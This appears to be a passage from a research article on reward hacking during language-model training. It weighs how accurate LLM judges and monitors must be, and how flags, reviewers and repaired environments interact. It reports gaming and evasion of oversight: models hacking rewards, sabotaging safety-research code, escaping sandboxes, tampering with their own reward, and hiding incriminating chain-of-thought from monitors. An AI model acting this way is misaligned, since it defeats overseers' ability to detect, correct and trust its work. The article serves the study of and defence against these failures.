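A judge used to find bad environments can be less accurate than one used to penalize hacks, because its verdicts on many rollouts can be combined. Qwen3 235B, which was slightly too weak for a penalty, missed 32.7% of hacks and falsely flagged 3.5% of clean rollouts. A judge with those error rates would raise about 35 flags in 1,000 rollouts from a clean environment, and about 67 if 5% of the rollouts were hacks. If its errors were random, a developer who investigated every environment with more than 50 flags would wrongly investigate less than 1% of clean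 environments and miss less than 1% of those with a 5% hack rate. This calculation wouldn't hold if the errors followed a pattern, since the judge might flag a whole clean environment for its unusual style or miss the only hack that another environment allows.

Repairing the training environment also works in cases where a penalty of ordinary size can't. Anthropic found that environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour when they are vulnerable to cheating or when a model can't solve them without it. If a task is impossible to solve honestly, a penalty no larger than the reward for passing can't make honest attempts score higher than hacking, even with a perfect judge, because honest attempts never pass.

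### People who overrule the judge

Anthropic gives no miss or false-alarm rates for its monitors, but it reports one source of error that the small experiments don't have. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Dismissals like these raise the miss rate of the whole process. If a monitor finds 95% of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags, 24% of the flawed environments remain in use. False alarms probably contribute to wrong dismissals, because reviewers who see many of them have reason to distrust the next flag. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags and working to make the monitors more precise.

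Precision is especially hard to achieve when hacks are rare. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, based on Anthropic's review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. A judge that caught 90% of these attempts would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045%, or one in every 2,200 other episodes, for half its flags to be right. The most accurate judge that Wong and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate about a hundred times higher on programming problems.

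One response is to screen everything with a detector that uses little compute, then pass suspicious cases to more thorough checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that runs probes first, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally review by people. OpenAI uses it to monitor its models for misaligned behaviour in general, not only reward hacking.

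### Monitoring without teaching evasion

Both companies are careful about how they respond to a flag, because models could learn to evade detection. In the summer of 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It then built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, modified so that training would not encourage the model to evade it.

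Anthropic doesn't explain the modification. Discarding flagged episodes would be a form of screening, which doesn't stop undetected hacks from spreading. A developer who wants to avoid teaching evasion therefore still has to fix the environment or find another use for the flag.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT, which adds a separate set of parameters to the model. When a monitor flags a hack, the resulting update changes only those parameters, and the developer deletes them after training. Because a flag doesn't lower the reward, training puts little pressure on the model to avoid being flagged.

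In experiments by Hu and colleagues, deleting the added parameters could prevent even hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. If this works on large models, the method could still be useful with a judge that misses more hacks. So far, they have tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

### What undetected hacks do to a model

The break-even condition counts a missed hack as undeserved reward, but two Anthropic studies suggest that missed hacks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to hack, then trained it in real Anthropic programming environments that were vulnerable to those hacks. Once the model had learned to hack, it also misbehaved in other settings. When asked to work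 on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Preventing the hacks stopped this wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable also reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model hacked in more than 99% of cases. The instruction doesn't depend on a judge's accuracy, so it offers some protection against hacks that a judge misses, but it doesn't make the model better at the task.

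Anthropic's August 2026 post describes a larger test, in which the company trained an Opus-sized model on 80 environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several public Claude models.

The starting model provides a useful control, but the experiment doesn't show how many hacks a judge can safely miss. Anthropic chose environments that its monitors or reviewers had already identified, and trained on all of them without those protections. A production run with a working judge would contain fewer hacks, and the remaining ones would be the hardest to detect. Their effect could be weaker because they are rare, or different because the model has learned to conceal them.

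### Fewer flags do not always mean fewer hacks

Developers can also use a monitor to compare one model with the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it improved alignment at several stages, from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

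The card also reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Those changes could lower the number of flags without any change in behaviour. Suppose the older model misbehaves 1,000 times and the monitor catches 90%, for 900 flags. If the newer model gets 450 flags, the number of incidents depends on the monitor's catch rate:

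| Share of the newer model's incidents caught | Incidents | Change from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | −50% |
| 60% | 750 | −25% |
| 45% | 1,000 | none |

False alarms would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If 200 of the 900 flags and 200 of the 450 were mistaken, correct flags would have fallen by 64%, from 700 to 250. OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it told the model to avoid the monitors, so the catch rate is unlikely to have collapsed during ordinary work. The company also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

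Other evidence also suggests that cheating has become less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers changed their data, environments, grading and monitoring at about the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to more accurate judges.

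### Judges in the training of open-weight models

Some developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have limited their use of learned judges. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it used rule-based rewards for mathematics and programming because models can learn to hack a neural reward model during large-scale training. It used reward models for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to hacking.

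That limit is consistent with the small experiments in which policies took hundreds of steps to exploit a judge. Models, batch sizes and learning rates differ between runs, so step counts aren't directly comparable, and 400 steps is not a safe limit in general.

In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI reported manual accuracy checks of two reward models for mathematics. The model that gave a score directly was about 84.4% accurate, and the one that reasoned first, which Moonshot used in training, was 98.5% accurate. The first model's accuracy falls between VerifyBench's cut-offs of 81% and 92%, where the effect on training is unknown, and the second's is well above both. Both models had reference answers to compare with, so these figures don't apply to judges that detect reward hacking.

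### Where large models may differ from small ones

Like the small experiments, the OpenAI and Google results show that a judge's miss rate can rise as a policy trains against it. Neither company's result gives a minimum accuracy, because the comparisons test the effect of a penalty on reasoning without varying the judge's accuracy.

Large models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. The policies Wong and colleagues trained answered without written reasoning, so they could discover an evasion only by producing it and receiving a higher reward. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about what their grader will reward without special prompting. A model that does this could work out what a judge is likely to miss and try it deliberately. Anthropic says that monitoring and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

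Greater ability also raises the solve rate. At a solve rate of 80%, a judge needs a J of only 0.20 if the penalty equals the reward for passing. But developers tend to move on to harder tasks as models improve, which lowers the solve rate again.

The tasks that large models work on are also harder to judge. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model judge that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the recorded outcome. It had no record of what happened on the host computer or how the reward came about. On a small sample, the judge flagged 35% of hacks and 62.5% of honest runs, giving a J of −0.28. A penalty based on its verdicts would therefore have favoured hacking.

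Even a person with the full record may be unsure what counts as a hack. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a programming task in which models often assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. No answers existed, so the attempts gained nothing. METR counted them as hacks because earlier training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that others might not call them cheating.
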